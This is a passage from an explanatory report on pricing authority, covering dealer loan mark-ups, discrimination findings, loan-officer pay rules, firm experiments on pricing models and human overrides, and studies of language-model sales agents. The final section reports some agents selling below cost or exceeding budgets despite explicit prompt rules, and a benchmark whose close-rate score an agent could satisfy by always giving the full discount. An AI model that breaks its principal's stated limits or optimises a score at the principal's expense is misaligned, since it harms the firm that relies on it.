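| Optimised rates plus dealers' adjustments | 7.87% | 76.2% | $3,167 |

Without discretion, profit would have been 11.3% lower at the predicted rates and 8.9% lower at the lender's own rates. The comparison with the lender's rates is less reliable because the lender set them knowing that dealers would adjust them. Dealers charged more than the predicted rates and lost hardly any borrowers, which is consistent with the case for delegation. But the profit formula starts from everything the borrower pays, including any mark-up that goes to the dealer, so the 11.3% is better read as a combined gain to the lender and the dealer.

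Most of the gain came from the safest borrowers. Dealers raised these borrowers' rates by 14% on average, and profit on their loans would have been 14% lower at the lender's own rates. Dealers cut rates for the riskiest borrowers by 6%, and profit on those loans would have been 2% higher without the dealers' adjustments. Phillips and colleagues suggest that dealers undid the lender's increase for risk because they did not bear the risk themselves.

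The correlation between dealers' adjustments and acceptance could have a cause other than discretion. To check, Phillips and colleagues applied the method to 152,963 approved applications at an online lender that set every price centrally. There, the part of the rate that the first stage could not predict had no significant link with acceptance (p = 0.58). This supports their view that discretion explains the correlation, although the online data come from 2002 to 2004 and the market may have changed between the two samples.

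### Simulated central prices

The optimised rates come from a simulation, and no borrower received them. Phillips and colleagues estimated borrowers' responses from the earlier part of the data, then calculated the most profitable rate for each borrower in the last 12 months, allowing for expected losses from default. The simulated profit was 20% higher than the actual profit, and adding the dealers' old adjustments to the optimised rates raised it by less than one more percentage point.

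Much of the gain came from charging more. The average rate rose by almost a full point, and in most cases the best rate was above the permitted maximum, so the simulation charged the maximum. The result therefore partly reflects that this lender's rates were too low, which it could have corrected without taking authority away from dealers. The small extra gain from dealers' adjustments is also weak evidence against discretion, because dealers were adjusting a different set of rates and would presumably have made different adjustments if the lender had given them better rates.

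The online lender set its prices centrally but was charging too much. In the same kind of simulation, its average rate fell from 6.2% to 4.9% and its profit rose by 38%. Setting good central prices requires a good estimate of demand, which a lender may not have when it takes away discretion. Phillips also worked for Nomis Solutions, a pricing software company with a commercial interest in the case for optimised central prices.

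A further weakness is that dealers can send a loan to another lender, and they would have a strong incentive to do so if the lender fixed the rate and left them nothing to earn. Amaral, Kolsarici and Nediak (2023), in *The impact of discriminatory pricing based on customer risk*, included the dealer's choice of lender in a study of 68,163 applications that a large North American lender received from dealers between June and December 2015.

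This lender gave dealers a list of six rates, each with its own commission. The highest averaged 6.65% and paid the dealer $1,137, while the lowest averaged 3.98% and paid $109. Dealers chose the highest rate for 55% of applications and the lowest for 1%. They did not always choose the highest because they also considered the chance that the lender would approve the loan and the borrower would accept it. This pay plan encourages higher prices, unlike a revenue commission on packaging machines, which encourages lower ones.

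Amaral and colleagues modelled the dealer's choice, the lender's approval and the borrower's acceptance in turn. They then searched for the single rate and commission in each risk class that would earn the lender the most, with a competitor offering dealers a 5.45% loan and a 2.92% commission:

| Borrowers | Current rate | Optimised rate | Current commission | Optimised commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
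| Lowest risk | 5.92% | 5.65% | 3.28% | 4.54% |
| Middle | 6.24% | 6.11% | 3.59% | 4.32% |
| Highest risk | 6.39% | 6.72% | 3.72% | 3.06% |

Profit rose by 34% in the simulation, which changed both interest rates and dealer commissions. The change in commissions was larger. For the safest borrowers, who made up more than half of all applicants, the rate fell by about a quarter of a point while the dealer's commission rose by more than a third. Some of the 34% must come from paying dealers to bring in better loans, which the lender could have done while still letting them choose the rate. The simulation also keeps the competitor's offer fixed, although a real competitor losing its safest borrowers would probably respond.

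Amaral and colleagues stress that the lender and the dealer had much the same information about each borrower, including income and risk class. In theory, a lender then has little reason to delegate pricing. The result is weaker evidence about the packaging machine, where a visit gives the salesperson information that no application form contains.

They also suggest that pricing by risk would give riskier borrowers better access to loans. The simulation does not test this, because the chance of approval in their model does not depend on the rate.

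### Prices that nobody quoted

Each record shows how one customer responded to one price. Phillips and colleagues assumed that a borrower who accepted 8% would also have accepted 7%, and that one who refused 8% would also have refused 9%. The records don't show whether the borrower who accepted 8% would also have accepted 9%. A simulation that mostly raises rates depends on that answer, which has to come from the demand model.

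In the simulation, 78% of borrowers accept the optimised rates. By a rough calculation, the gain would disappear if acceptance fell to 65%, assuming the borrowers who refuse are about as profitable as the rest. An error of 13 percentage points would be large at the rates dealers actually charged, where the model predicts acceptance well. It is more plausible at rates nearly a percentage point higher, particularly because the data contain no reliable information on competitors.

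The software records are less complete in this respect because they contain only closed deals. The 7,912 deals exclude any that a salesperson lost by refusing a discount. If some of the discounted deals would never have closed at a higher price, the vendor lost less than 6–8% of revenue.

Buyers and sellers also adapt to a pricing policy, so their behaviour under an old policy imperfectly predicts their behaviour under a new one. The reader who commented on Kwak's post said that software companies had trained customers to wait for the end of the quarter. If a vendor stopped giving quarter-end discounts, customers would still expect them, at least for a while.

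Larkin's evidence that pay affects prices is stronger than the estimates of what a different policy would earn, because Larkin compares prices that salespeople actually agreed to. To learn what other prices would earn, a firm has to try them on comparable customers, as field tests of automated price advice have done.

### Who pays the mark-up

The profit from a dealer's discretion comes from borrowers who pay more than the lender's own rate. Phillips and colleagues note that some borrowers don't know the rate is negotiable and take the first one they hear. Two people with the same credit record can then pay different rates because only one of them asked for a lower one.

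The lender's rate already reflects the risk of default, so credit risk does not obviously explain why one group of borrowers would pay larger mark-ups than another. In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, and the Justice Department brought such a case against the car lender Ally. They estimated that Black borrowers paid average mark-ups about 0.29 percentage points higher than white borrowers did. The gap was 0.20 points for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty. On a five-year loan of $24,500 at about 6%, an extra 0.29 points costs the borrower roughly $200.

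For these figures, the regulators estimated borrowers' race from names and addresses because car lenders generally may not record it, and this method misclassifies some people. An average gap across a lender's whole business also doesn't show whether individual dealers charged minority borrowers more than their other customers or whether minority borrowers more often bought from dealers who charged everyone more.

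Mortgage data allow a cleaner comparison. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied American mortgages on which government-backed institutions took on the default risk, so lenders had little reason to charge for it. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than others with equivalent risk, which cost them over $450 million a year. Online lenders showed similar gaps on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller ones on some government-insured loans. Removing the salesperson therefore doesn't necessarily remove the disparity, because a program that charges more wherever borrowers shop around less can produce the same gap.

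American law has become less favourable to claims that rest on such averages. The "effects test" lets a court find discrimination from a policy's results without proof of intent. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this test, according to CU Times' *CFPB issues correction to proposed fair lending rule signals narrower discrimination standard* (2026). The final rule takes effect in July 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB releases 2026 regulatory agenda detailing planned rulemakings* (2026).

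### The rule on loan officers' pay

In the United States, a federal rule also generally bars mortgage lenders and brokers from basing a loan officer's pay on the interest rate, any other term of the loan, or a proxy for a term. National Mortgage Professional's *CHLA Uses Trump Mortgage Order To Renew Push For LO Comp Reform* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to weaken loan officers' incentive to steer borrowers into worse loans. A loan officer may still earn a fixed percentage of the amount lent. The rule doesn't cover car loans, so a dealer may still earn more from a higher rate.

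A loan officer paid a percentage of the loan amount has no reason to push the rate up, but she also has no reason to resist a discount, like a seller paid a fixed fee per sale. On a $200,000 mortgage with a 1% commission, she earns $2,000 at any rate the borrower accepts and nothing if the borrower leaves. The lender therefore has to protect its margin by setting rates centrally or limiting the discounts loan officers may give.

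The Community Home Lenders of America, a trade group, objects that the rule stops lenders from cutting a loan officer's commission to save a deal. If matching a competitor's offer would cost $1,000, the lender has to cover all of it and still pay the full $2,000 commission. The group says this discourages small mortgages and competitive discounts. It wants the rule to cover only payments between separate companies, so that lenders could pay their own employees as they choose. That would let a loan officer share the cost of a discount, but it would also let a lender pay the officer more for selling a more expensive loan. National Mortgage Professional reports that brokers' advocates support narrower reforms and have warned that removing the restrictions entirely could revive steering.

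The rule has been in effect since January 2014. In June 2025 the CFPB listed it for rescission among proposals it sent for White House review, according to *CFPB Post-Crisis Mortgage Loan Pay Rule Eyed for Trump Rollback* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025). A year later, *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB* (Furlan Nunes, 2026) reported that the agency was preparing a request for information that might cover changes to the rule. The request, which the trade group answered in August 2026, did not specifically ask for comment on loan officers' pay, and by then the CFPB had neither proposed nor adopted a change. *Industry disappointed CFPB hasn't done more on LO comp, TRID* (Sexton, 2026) describes lenders as still frustrated in mid-October. Competitors have meanwhile tried to enforce the rule themselves. *Loandepot, West Capital Lending to argue LO Comp Rule suit* (Martinez, 2026)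 reports on a case in which the lender Loandepot argues that a local rival has no standing to sue it under a law meant to protect borrowers.

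## Experiments inside firms

Several firms have changed how they set prices for some sales but not others, which lets researchers make a comparison they can't make with ordinary sales records.

### Two dealerships in India

*Effectiveness of Price Delegation*, a dissertation study by Gangadhar at the Indian School of Business, compared two dealerships that sold the same brand of vehicle in separate territories over five financial years. At first, salespeople needed a manager's approval for any discount, and the dealership bore the cost. From the third year, one dealership let its salespeople discount without approval. It also began paying them a commission on add-ons, such as accessories and insurance, and made them fund their discounts from that commission. A salesperson who had earned INR 2,000 in add-on commission so far that month could give buyers up to INR 2,000 off.

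These salespeople bore the whole of any discount, so they had a strong reason to avoid over-discounting. A seller on a typical revenue commission bears only a few percent. The rule could even make them refuse discounts that would have left the dealership a profit. Suppose a sale is worth INR 500 to a salesperson, counting both commission and progress towards her bonus, and the buyer will leave without a discount of INR 1,000. She would let the buyer go, even though the dealership's gross profit averaged about INR 5,000 per vehicle before the change.

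Gangadhar estimates that the new scheme added about 36 vehicle sales and INR 371,693 (roughly $5,500 at the time) of gross profit a month. Salespeople's total incentive pay rose by INR 73,485 a month, about a fifth of the extra gross profit. The brand's local market share rose by 11 percentage points relative to the other territory.

Buyers came back for more servicing, but later add-on transactions fell by 53 a year. Combined annual revenue from paid services and free services, which the manufacturer reimburses, rose by INR 41,733, while revenue from later add-ons fell by INR 36,162. Salespeople had probably sold many of those add-ons with the vehicle, so some of the extra profit at the time of sale may have replaced profit from later visits.

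The yearly sales totals make the main result harder to interpret:

| Financial year | Vehicles sold, delegation from 2017–18 | Vehicles sold, no delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 892 | 784 |
| 2016–17 | 1,288 | 1,133 |
| 2017–18 | 1,419 | 1,092 |
| 2018–19 | 3,343 | 1,281 |
| 2019–20 | 3,311 | 1,203 |

Sales at the delegating dealership rose by only 10% in the first year of the scheme, then more than doubled in the second. Salespeople may have needed a year to learn how to use their new authority, but something else may also have happened at that dealership in 2018–19.

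On these totals, the delegating dealership gained about 114 vehicles a month relative to the other. Gangadhar's regression estimate of 36 is much lower because it also accounts for the number of salespeople and their total salary. That estimate is too low if delegation brought in the business that made hiring worthwhile, but it may still be too high if the dealership was expanding for other reasons.

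Gangadhar calls the study a field experiment but does not report choosing at random which dealership would delegate. With only two sites, a local event such as a competitor closing could produce the same pattern, and the small reported margins of error cannot account for that. In a simpler version of the regression, the estimate of 36 vehicles is significant only at the 10% level.

The dealership also introduced delegation and the add-on commission together. The commission alone could have raised profit by giving salespeople a reason to sell more add-ons. Separating the two effects would take a third dealership that paid the commission but still required approval for discounts. The study reports no figures on discounts, so it can't show whether salespeople used their authority well or just discounted less.

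### Fixing the price of one car

In October 2024, a large Chinese carmaker ended price negotiation on one model and fixed its price at 99,800 yuan, compared with a list price of 125,900 yuan. The same salespeople, under the same pay plan, continued to negotiate the prices of the carmaker's other models.

*Selling the Haggle* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect over the following month. Because the policy covered the whole country and salespeople could steer buyers towards other models, neither other dealers nor other models provided an unaffected comparison. The study therefore compared 688 dealers with a weighted average of dealers in the same network during the same weeks of 2023.

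Sales of the fixed-price model fell by 11.8%, and dealers' total sales fell by 8.5%. Too high a price seems unlikely to explain the declines, because 79% of the dealers had previously charged more than 99,800 yuan on average. Sales of the model fell by 13.1% at those dealers and by 14.8% at the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues argue that haggling helps salespeople close a sale, whatever the final price. When they couldn't haggle over the fixed-price model, salespeople had reason to steer hesitant buyers towards models with negotiable prices. Among buyers who first asked about the fixed-price model and later bought a car, the share who chose a different model rose from 30% to 41%. The number who switched rose by 6.6% at dealers whose salespeople had relied most on discussing price, and by 3.1% at the others.

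A lower average price can still be too high for some buyers. If half of a dealer's customers used to pay 105,000 yuan and half paid 97,000, a single price of 99,800 is below the old average of 101,000, but some of the customers who paid 97,000 may leave. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from the loss of haggling as a selling technique. The fall in total sales also nearly disappears when they compare individual salespeople instead of dealers.

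The reported figures cover sales but not profit. Where both the average price and the number sold fell, the model almost certainly earned less, although buyers who switched to other models would have made up some of the difference. The result supports giving salespeople some pricing authority, at least when their pay depends on closing sales and they have other products to offer. It covers only one month, so it can't show whether salespeople later found other ways to sell the fixed-price model.

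### Advice from a model of the salesperson

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, let salespeople set the final price and changed only the advice they received. They worked with an American metals retailer that sells mostly aluminium to local industrial firms. The retailer has no price catalogue because it sells thousands of items, often cut to order, and metal prices keep changing. Salespeople therefore price every line of every quote, and the buyer usually accepts or rejects it without further haggling.

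For each of the 17 salespeople, the researchers fitted a regression to her own past quotes. With *m* as the margin divided by the price, the regression has the form

log(m / (1 − m)) = client's usual level + weighted features of the order

The features include the weight and cost of the metal, whether it needs cutting, its current market price and how often the client buys. A version covering all the salespeople explained 67% of the variation in their pricing. The regression does not include whether past buyers accepted their quotes, so it reproduces a salesperson's pricing whether or not it worked. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping.

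The experiment ran for eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 lines. Each time a salesperson entered her prices, she received an email asking her to confirm or edit them. For a randomly chosen 58% of quotes, the email also showed the prices her model would have set. The other emails showed only her own prices, so the request to reconsider was the same in both groups.

Gross profit averaged $105.11 per line with the advice and $94.16 without it, a gain that Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer report as 11%. If the advice had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. They estimate that the advice added $26,000 in profit over the eight days, or $1.4 million over a year. The gain came from buyers accepting more quotes, since profit on accepted lines did not change significantly.

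A model that imitates a salesperson's pricing can improve on it by being more consistent. In Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), Netzer describes people as "not very good at repeating things in a consistent way". The metals salespeople tended to cut their margins the day after buyers had accepted an unusually large share of their quotes. Those acceptances shouldn't affect what buyers will pay the next day, and the model's pricing advice offset most of this tendency.

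Salespeople rarely followed the advice, and several thought it would suit colleagues better because their own clients were different. They moved 19.5% of the treated lines towards the model's price, but salespeople in the other group, who could not see that price, also moved 14.1% of their lines towards it. By this measure, the advice moved prices towards the model's on only about one extra line in twenty.

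That is a small change to produce an 11% gain. Most lines in both groups kept the salesperson's original price, yet buyers accepted 52% of these lines in the treated group and 45% in the other group. Buyers usually accept or reject a quote as a whole, so a discount on one line may have helped sell the others. Chance may also have contributed in such a short test.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer suggest that the experiment may understate the benefit of automation, because salespeople ignored so much of the advice. However, the results for unchanged lines give reason to suspect that the experiment overstates the benefit of advice. A longer trial would help settle this, as would one in which the model set some prices without the salesperson's involvement.

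### Letting the model set the price

The retailer would not risk a trial of that kind, so Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated one. They used 18 months of quotes to estimate how buyers responded to price, then calculated expected profit on 11,621 quotes from the next six months. The published abstract of *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* repeats the 11% from the experiment but gives no figures for the simulation, so the simulation figures below come from the working-paper version.

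| Who sets the price | Expected profit | Gain over salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | $2,417,149 | – |
| Each salesperson's own model | $2,536,058 | 4.9% |
| Models that share information across salespeople | $2,575,836 | 6.6% |
| Salesperson if her price is far from her model's, otherwise the model | $2,578,852 | 6.7% |
| A program chooses between salesperson and model for each quote | $2,606,208 | 7.8% |

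In the last row, the program uses the order and the client to predict whether the salesperson's price or her model's price will earn more. It assigned 68% of quotes to the model.

The ranking depends heavily on the estimate of how buyers respond to price. By a rough calculation from the reported estimates, raising the average price of $3.41 a pound by 10% would reduce the acceptance rate only from about 61% to 60%. Almost any price increase would then be profitable, so the top-ranked rule may just be the one that charges more on large orders.

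In the experiment, by contrast, the gain came from selling more often. Buyers accepted 50% of the lines on which the model recommended a lower price and the salesperson reduced hers. In the group without advice, they accepted 25% of the lines on which the model would have recommended a cut and the salesperson made one on her own. Salespeople chose which prices to change, so these figures don't isolate the effect of price, but they cast doubt on the idea that price hardly matters.

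The simulation is therefore weaker evidence for full automation than the experiment is for advice. The program's choices raise the same concern, because the program assigned the model 79% of the quotes on which the model would charge more than the salesperson, but only 50% of those on which it would charge less.

### Monthly targets and the limits of imitation

The metals salespeople earn a percentage of their gross profit, which should encourage them to protect margins. But the percentage depends on whether they reach a monthly target of $50,000, $60,000 or $80,000, and whether their branch reaches its own. Like a quarterly bonus, this target gives a salesperson a reason to accept lower prices when she is just short of it.

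Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer examined whether salespeople accepted lower margins before reaching their targets, using quotes from the last ten days of each month. Margins averaged 41.7% of the price before salespeople reached their targets and 42.5% afterwards. The margins that the researchers' models would have set hardly changed, which suggests that the orders were similar. Profit per quote, counting rejected quotes as zero, averaged $170 before the target and $206 afterwards, so the lower prices did not bring in enough extra sales to make up for the lower margins.

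The change in margin is small and could be due to chance, although the change relative to the model's margin is statistically significant. The researchers also had to infer which of the three targets each person was aiming for. They assumed it was the one closest to that person's profit for the month, which nobody could have known while that person was still quoting prices.

They then built a model that also used progress towards the target to predict a salesperson's price. In the simulation, this model earned $2,035,067, which is 20% less than the original model's $2,536,058. The working paper instead compares the $2,035,067 with $2,417,149, a shortfall of 16%. It calls the $2,417,149 the original model's profit, but elsewhere gives the same figure as what the salespeople's own prices would earn.

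A change in margin of less than one percentage point seems too small to explain such a large loss, so that model may have had other faults. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a salesperson's progress towards her target helps predict what she will charge but not what the buyer would pay. A program that imitates her response to targets will reproduce the discounts without earning the bonus that motivated them.

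Closer imitation also did worse in another test. A more flexible machine-learning model predicted salespeople's prices on new quotes more accurately than the simple regression, but its simulated profit was about 14% lower. Its prices averaged $3.08 a pound, compared with $3.28 for the regression. The size of the loss is uncertain because the demand estimate is in doubt, but matching salespeople's past prices is clearly another proxy, a different goal from earning the most profit.

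Leaving targets out of the model does not fully remove their influence. Suppose a salesperson sets a margin of 40% on three quarters of her quotes, when she is below her target, and 44% on the rest. A model trained without the targets will learn something close to the average of 41%. It will price more consistently than she does, but if 44% was the right margin, its prices will always be too low. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer accept that their method can remove day-to-day inconsistency but not a mistake that a salesperson makes in all her pricing.

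Firms can also make targets more tempting to game without changing how much they pay. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, tested an idea from behavioural economics that people work harder to avoid losing money they already have than to earn the same amount. They randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive their sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance, in which case they had to return the money if they missed their targets.

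Prepaying dealerships' bonuses reduced sales by an estimated 5%, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months. Pierce and colleagues argue that prepayment increased the incentive to game the bonus scheme, because a dealership that feels a missed target as a loss has more reason to secure the bonus at the expense of other sales. The experiment shows that stronger motivation to reach a target can leave the firm worse off, though it did not test pricing authority.

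### Which prices to leave to people

In the simulation, the metals salespeople did better than their models on orders that were unusually light or heavy, on metal that was unusually cheap or expensive, and on quotes with many lines. The regression has fewer comparable cases for such orders, and the salesperson may know something that is not in the data. For example, a client might mention on the phone that the order is urgent.

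The experiment provides some direct evidence of such knowledge. Salespeople who saw the model's advice occasionally moved their price in the opposite direction. On 44 lines, they raised a price that the model had recommended cutting, and buyers accepted 52% of them. In the group without advice, salespeople made the same kind of increase on 42 lines, and buyers accepted 26%. The advice may have led salespeople to go against the model only when they had a good reason, though the samples are too small to confirm this.

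The gains also varied with the salespeople's expertise. At the researchers' request, the retailer's chief executive divided most of the salespeople into a more expert and a less expert group. In the simulation, replacing salespeople with models of them raised profit by $14.85 per quote for the less expert group and $5.21 for the more expert group. Letting the program return some quotes to the salesperson added another $9.17 per quote for the more expert group and $3.42 for the less expert group.

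Salespeople add less when the model is better. When the models shared information across the sales force, returning some quotes to salespeople raised total profit by only 1.8%. The simulation does not include the cost of having salespeople price those quotes, which the retailer would have to weigh against this gain.

At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms set most prices and employees can override them. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) contrasts this arrangement with hotel pricing software that only recommends room rates to managers. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested the overrides, involving more than 700,000 products in total.

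The first experiment covered products for which employees' overrides were expected to do badly, based on a forecast of profit margins. Blocking those overrides significantly increased profit. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the research, reports that employees often applied the same discount in every national market, whereas the algorithm could set a different price in each.

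The second experiment covered the full range of products and blocked every override. Revenue fell, but profit did not change significantly. Closer analysis found that the overrides with the best forecasts had been adding to profit, which explains how both results can be true. For example, if 60 overrides each lose the firm €20 and 40 others each earn it €30, blocking all 100 leaves profit unchanged, but blocking only the 60 that lose money raises it by €1,200.

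Zalando's revenue fell when the firm blocked all overrides, so a manager who watched only revenue would have wrongly concluded that employees should keep full authority. The average effect on profit would also have been misleading, because it suggested that the overrides made no difference.

Both firms therefore had reason to decide case by case whether a person or an algorithm should set the price. At the metals retailer, where people normally set prices, the simulation moved routine orders to a model. Zalando normally left pricing to algorithms, and its experiments identified which human overrides were worth keeping. Zalando's evidence is stronger on this point because the firm actually blocked overrides, whereas nobody at the metals retailer tested the program that divided quotes between people and the model.

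Selective blocking still depends on the quality of the forecast. An employee may override a price because she has just learned that a rival has run out of stock. If the forecast lacks that information, it may predict a poor result, and the firm may block an override that would have made money. A firm can check for this by allowing a random sample of the overrides it would normally block and comparing profit in those cases with profit in the cases where it blocked the override.

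## Tests of language models instructed to sell or set prices

The pricing programs at the metals retailer and Zalando worked from sales data. A language model can start selling from a page of written instructions, which have to set its goals as a pay plan does for a salesperson.

### The prompt as a contract

A prompt is the text an operator gives a model before it starts work. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, treat it as a contract between a principal, such as a firm, and an AI agent. Like any contract, it can't cover every situation. A firm can roughly predict what a salesperson who wants more money for less effort will do in the situations left out. An AI model will follow tendencies from its training, which the firm can discover only by trying the model out. The paper calls this problem "specification hazard". Results then depend less on how the principal structures incentives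 and more on whether the agent does what the principal meant.

Each participant in the experiment wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. A seller without a deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer without one could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so the buyer and seller in each deal split $4,000. A participant's bonus was one thousandth of her two agents' average gain. If her seller got $20,500 and her buyer paid $20,000, they gained $2,500 and $2,000, and she earned $2.25. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts.

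The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated the sale as when people negotiated it themselves. Everyone had the same goal, so stating a goal was not enough to make the agents do about equally well. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk by Imas, adds that people most often split the gain equally, while the agents' results were spread broadly.

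According to Bronevetsky's summary, who was behind each agent accounted for 73% of the variation, and differences between their prompts accounted for 63%. Measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience accounted for about 17%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. Switching models made little difference.

For a firm that uses seller agents, this means that results depend on the skill of whoever writes the prompt, rather than on the varying skill of its salespeople. Salespeople differ in the mistakes they make, while every copy of an agent repeats the same ones across deals. However, the participants were writing for a bonus of a few dollars, and a firm could probably remove the worst errors by testing its prompt on thousands of practice sales.

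Bronevetsky describes a bad prompt in this experiment as one that sets strict boundaries, such as a minimum and maximum price, and a good prompt as one that fully explains the strategy and overall goal. A prompt with only a price range lets the agent choose a price but gives it no reason to prefer one permitted price to another.

An agent's tone is also associated with its results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from entrants in a competition, which MIT Sloan describes as a round-robin tournament. Agents that expressed gratitude and asked questions reached more deals, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. An instruction to be friendly may therefore improve the close rate more than the price. The findings are correlations across prompts that differed in many other ways, so they don't show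 what adding one friendly sentence would do.

### Sellers that know their cost

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave every seller agent the same short instructions, which were to seek the highest profit and reject any price below wholesale cost. Each seller had access to the product's list price and wholesale cost. The researchers collected data on 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and used 50 of them in the main tests. A second language model played the buyer, with a budget that ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the list price.

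Nine models played both buyer and seller: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Zhu and colleagues measured the discount from list price, the share of negotiations that ended in a sale, and each seller's total profit.

GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many deals at low margins, while GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed few. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and sales volume, and earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, the least profitable seller. Choosing a seller agent by close rate would have favoured some of the least profitable models.

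Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weak seller by comparing 39 deals that several pairings had all completed. With DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, replacing a DeepSeek-R1 seller with GPT-3.5 cut the average price by 14.13%. Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) both call this a loss of profit, but the figure compares what buyers paid, before subtracting cost. The percentage loss of profit would be larger. If the packaging machine's price fell by 14.13% from $47,000, its margin would fall by 39%, from $17,000 to about $10,360. The average price is also a poor guide to ordinary products, because at about $1.4 million per deal it must be dominated by the houses.

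Some sellers also sold below cost, breaking the only rule that required no judgment. The smaller Qwen model did so in 7.9% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 5.8%, compared with less than 1% for GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and both DeepSeek models. Most sellers did worse when the buyer's budget was below cost and the only correct response was to refuse the sale. Even o4-mini, which made no such errors at any other budget, occasionally agreed to sell.

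Buyer agents also exceeded their budgets, in 11.8% of cases for the smaller Qwen model. When the budget was generous, buyers tended to accept the first price within it, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. If sellers treat a price floor in the same way, including the floor in the prompt could lower prices towards it. Zhu and colleagues did not test this because their sellers had a cost limit but no separate floor.

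### Message channel, discounting and patience

Most of those models were old by 2026. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer ones in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Language models play both the seller, who makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer, who resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

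Liang and Xu used three models from each of three companies:

| Level | OpenAI | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-32B |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B |

They scored each negotiation on how much of the available joint profit the two sides realised, how they divided it, and whether either side accepted a loss. The prompt told both agents to refuse any contract that would lose them money. When each model negotiated against itself, the flagship models never broke this rule, the middle models broke it in 0.6% of negotiations, and the baseline models broke it in 19.2%. Most of the baseline violations came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that do not reason step by step before answering.

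Following the rule did not guarantee a good price. Liang and Xu gave every model the same instructions, yet a GPT-5.2 seller facing a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 62% of the joint profit, while a Qwen3-Max seller facing a Qwen3-Max buyer kept 9%. When each sold to the other two flagship models, Qwen3-Max kept 27% and Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%. Imas and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered little, but their prompts varied from person to person.

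Liang and Xu then changed three features of the set-up, starting with the message channel. When agents could exchange only numbers, they reached agreement 96.4% of the time, down slightly from 98.9%, and the differences between companies' models persisted. The effect on price depended on the model. GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the joint profit rose from 42% to 51%, prices shifted in the seller's favour for Gemini's two stronger models, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. A firm therefore can't assume that restricting its agent to numbers will protect its margin.

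The other two changes concerned time. In the main tests, the prompt said that a profit agreed in round *n* was worth

profit × δⁿ⁻¹

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents patience. A profit of 1,000 agreed in the third round counts as 810 if δ is 0.9 but only 160 if δ is 0.4. Removing this discounting formula from the prompt lengthened negotiations from 3.4 rounds to 4.0. It did not detectably change how much joint profit the agents realised, and the companies' models kept the same order in how they divided it.

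Changing δ had a larger effect on the division. Buyers received 71% of the joint profit when the prompts made them patient and the sellers impatient, and 40% in the reverse case. The four factors in Liang and Xu's analysis explain only 15% of the total variation in buyers' shares. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation, so it accounts for about 14% of the total.

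A firm can write a prompt that makes it seem more or less patient than it really is. When the seller's true δ was 0.9, stating it truthfully gave the best average result for all nine models. When it was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more if the prompt gave it as 0.9. The 0.7 result resembles Bhardwaj's model, in which a firm gains by quoting its salespeople a cost above the true one. In both cases, the firm does better when its agent pursues a goal slightly different from the firm's own.

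The advantage may not hold in practice, because both agents in the test could read both values of δ. A real buyer would not see the seller's prompt, so overstating the seller's patience could help only by changing how the seller bargains. Liang and Xu also did not let the buyer's side adjust its own prompt in response.

### Margin per sale and total profit

A test's scoring can also be misleading. In *SmartSalesBench*, Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had small open models, including Llama3.1-8B and Phi3.5-mini, sell Samsung phones to simulated Indian shoppers. Each seller had a maximum discount of between 1,000 and 5,000 rupees, on phones priced from 17,999 to 164,999 rupees. The main measure of success was the close rate, so a seller could give the full discount on every phone without lowering its score on that measure.

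In one experiment, a store manager with the 5,000-rupee limit took over if the buyer still seemed uninterested after several turns. The close rate was 0.8 percentage points lower than in the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More pricing authority evidently did little to help close these sales, although the simulated shoppers had objections, such as privacy or loyalty to Apple, that a discount would not address.

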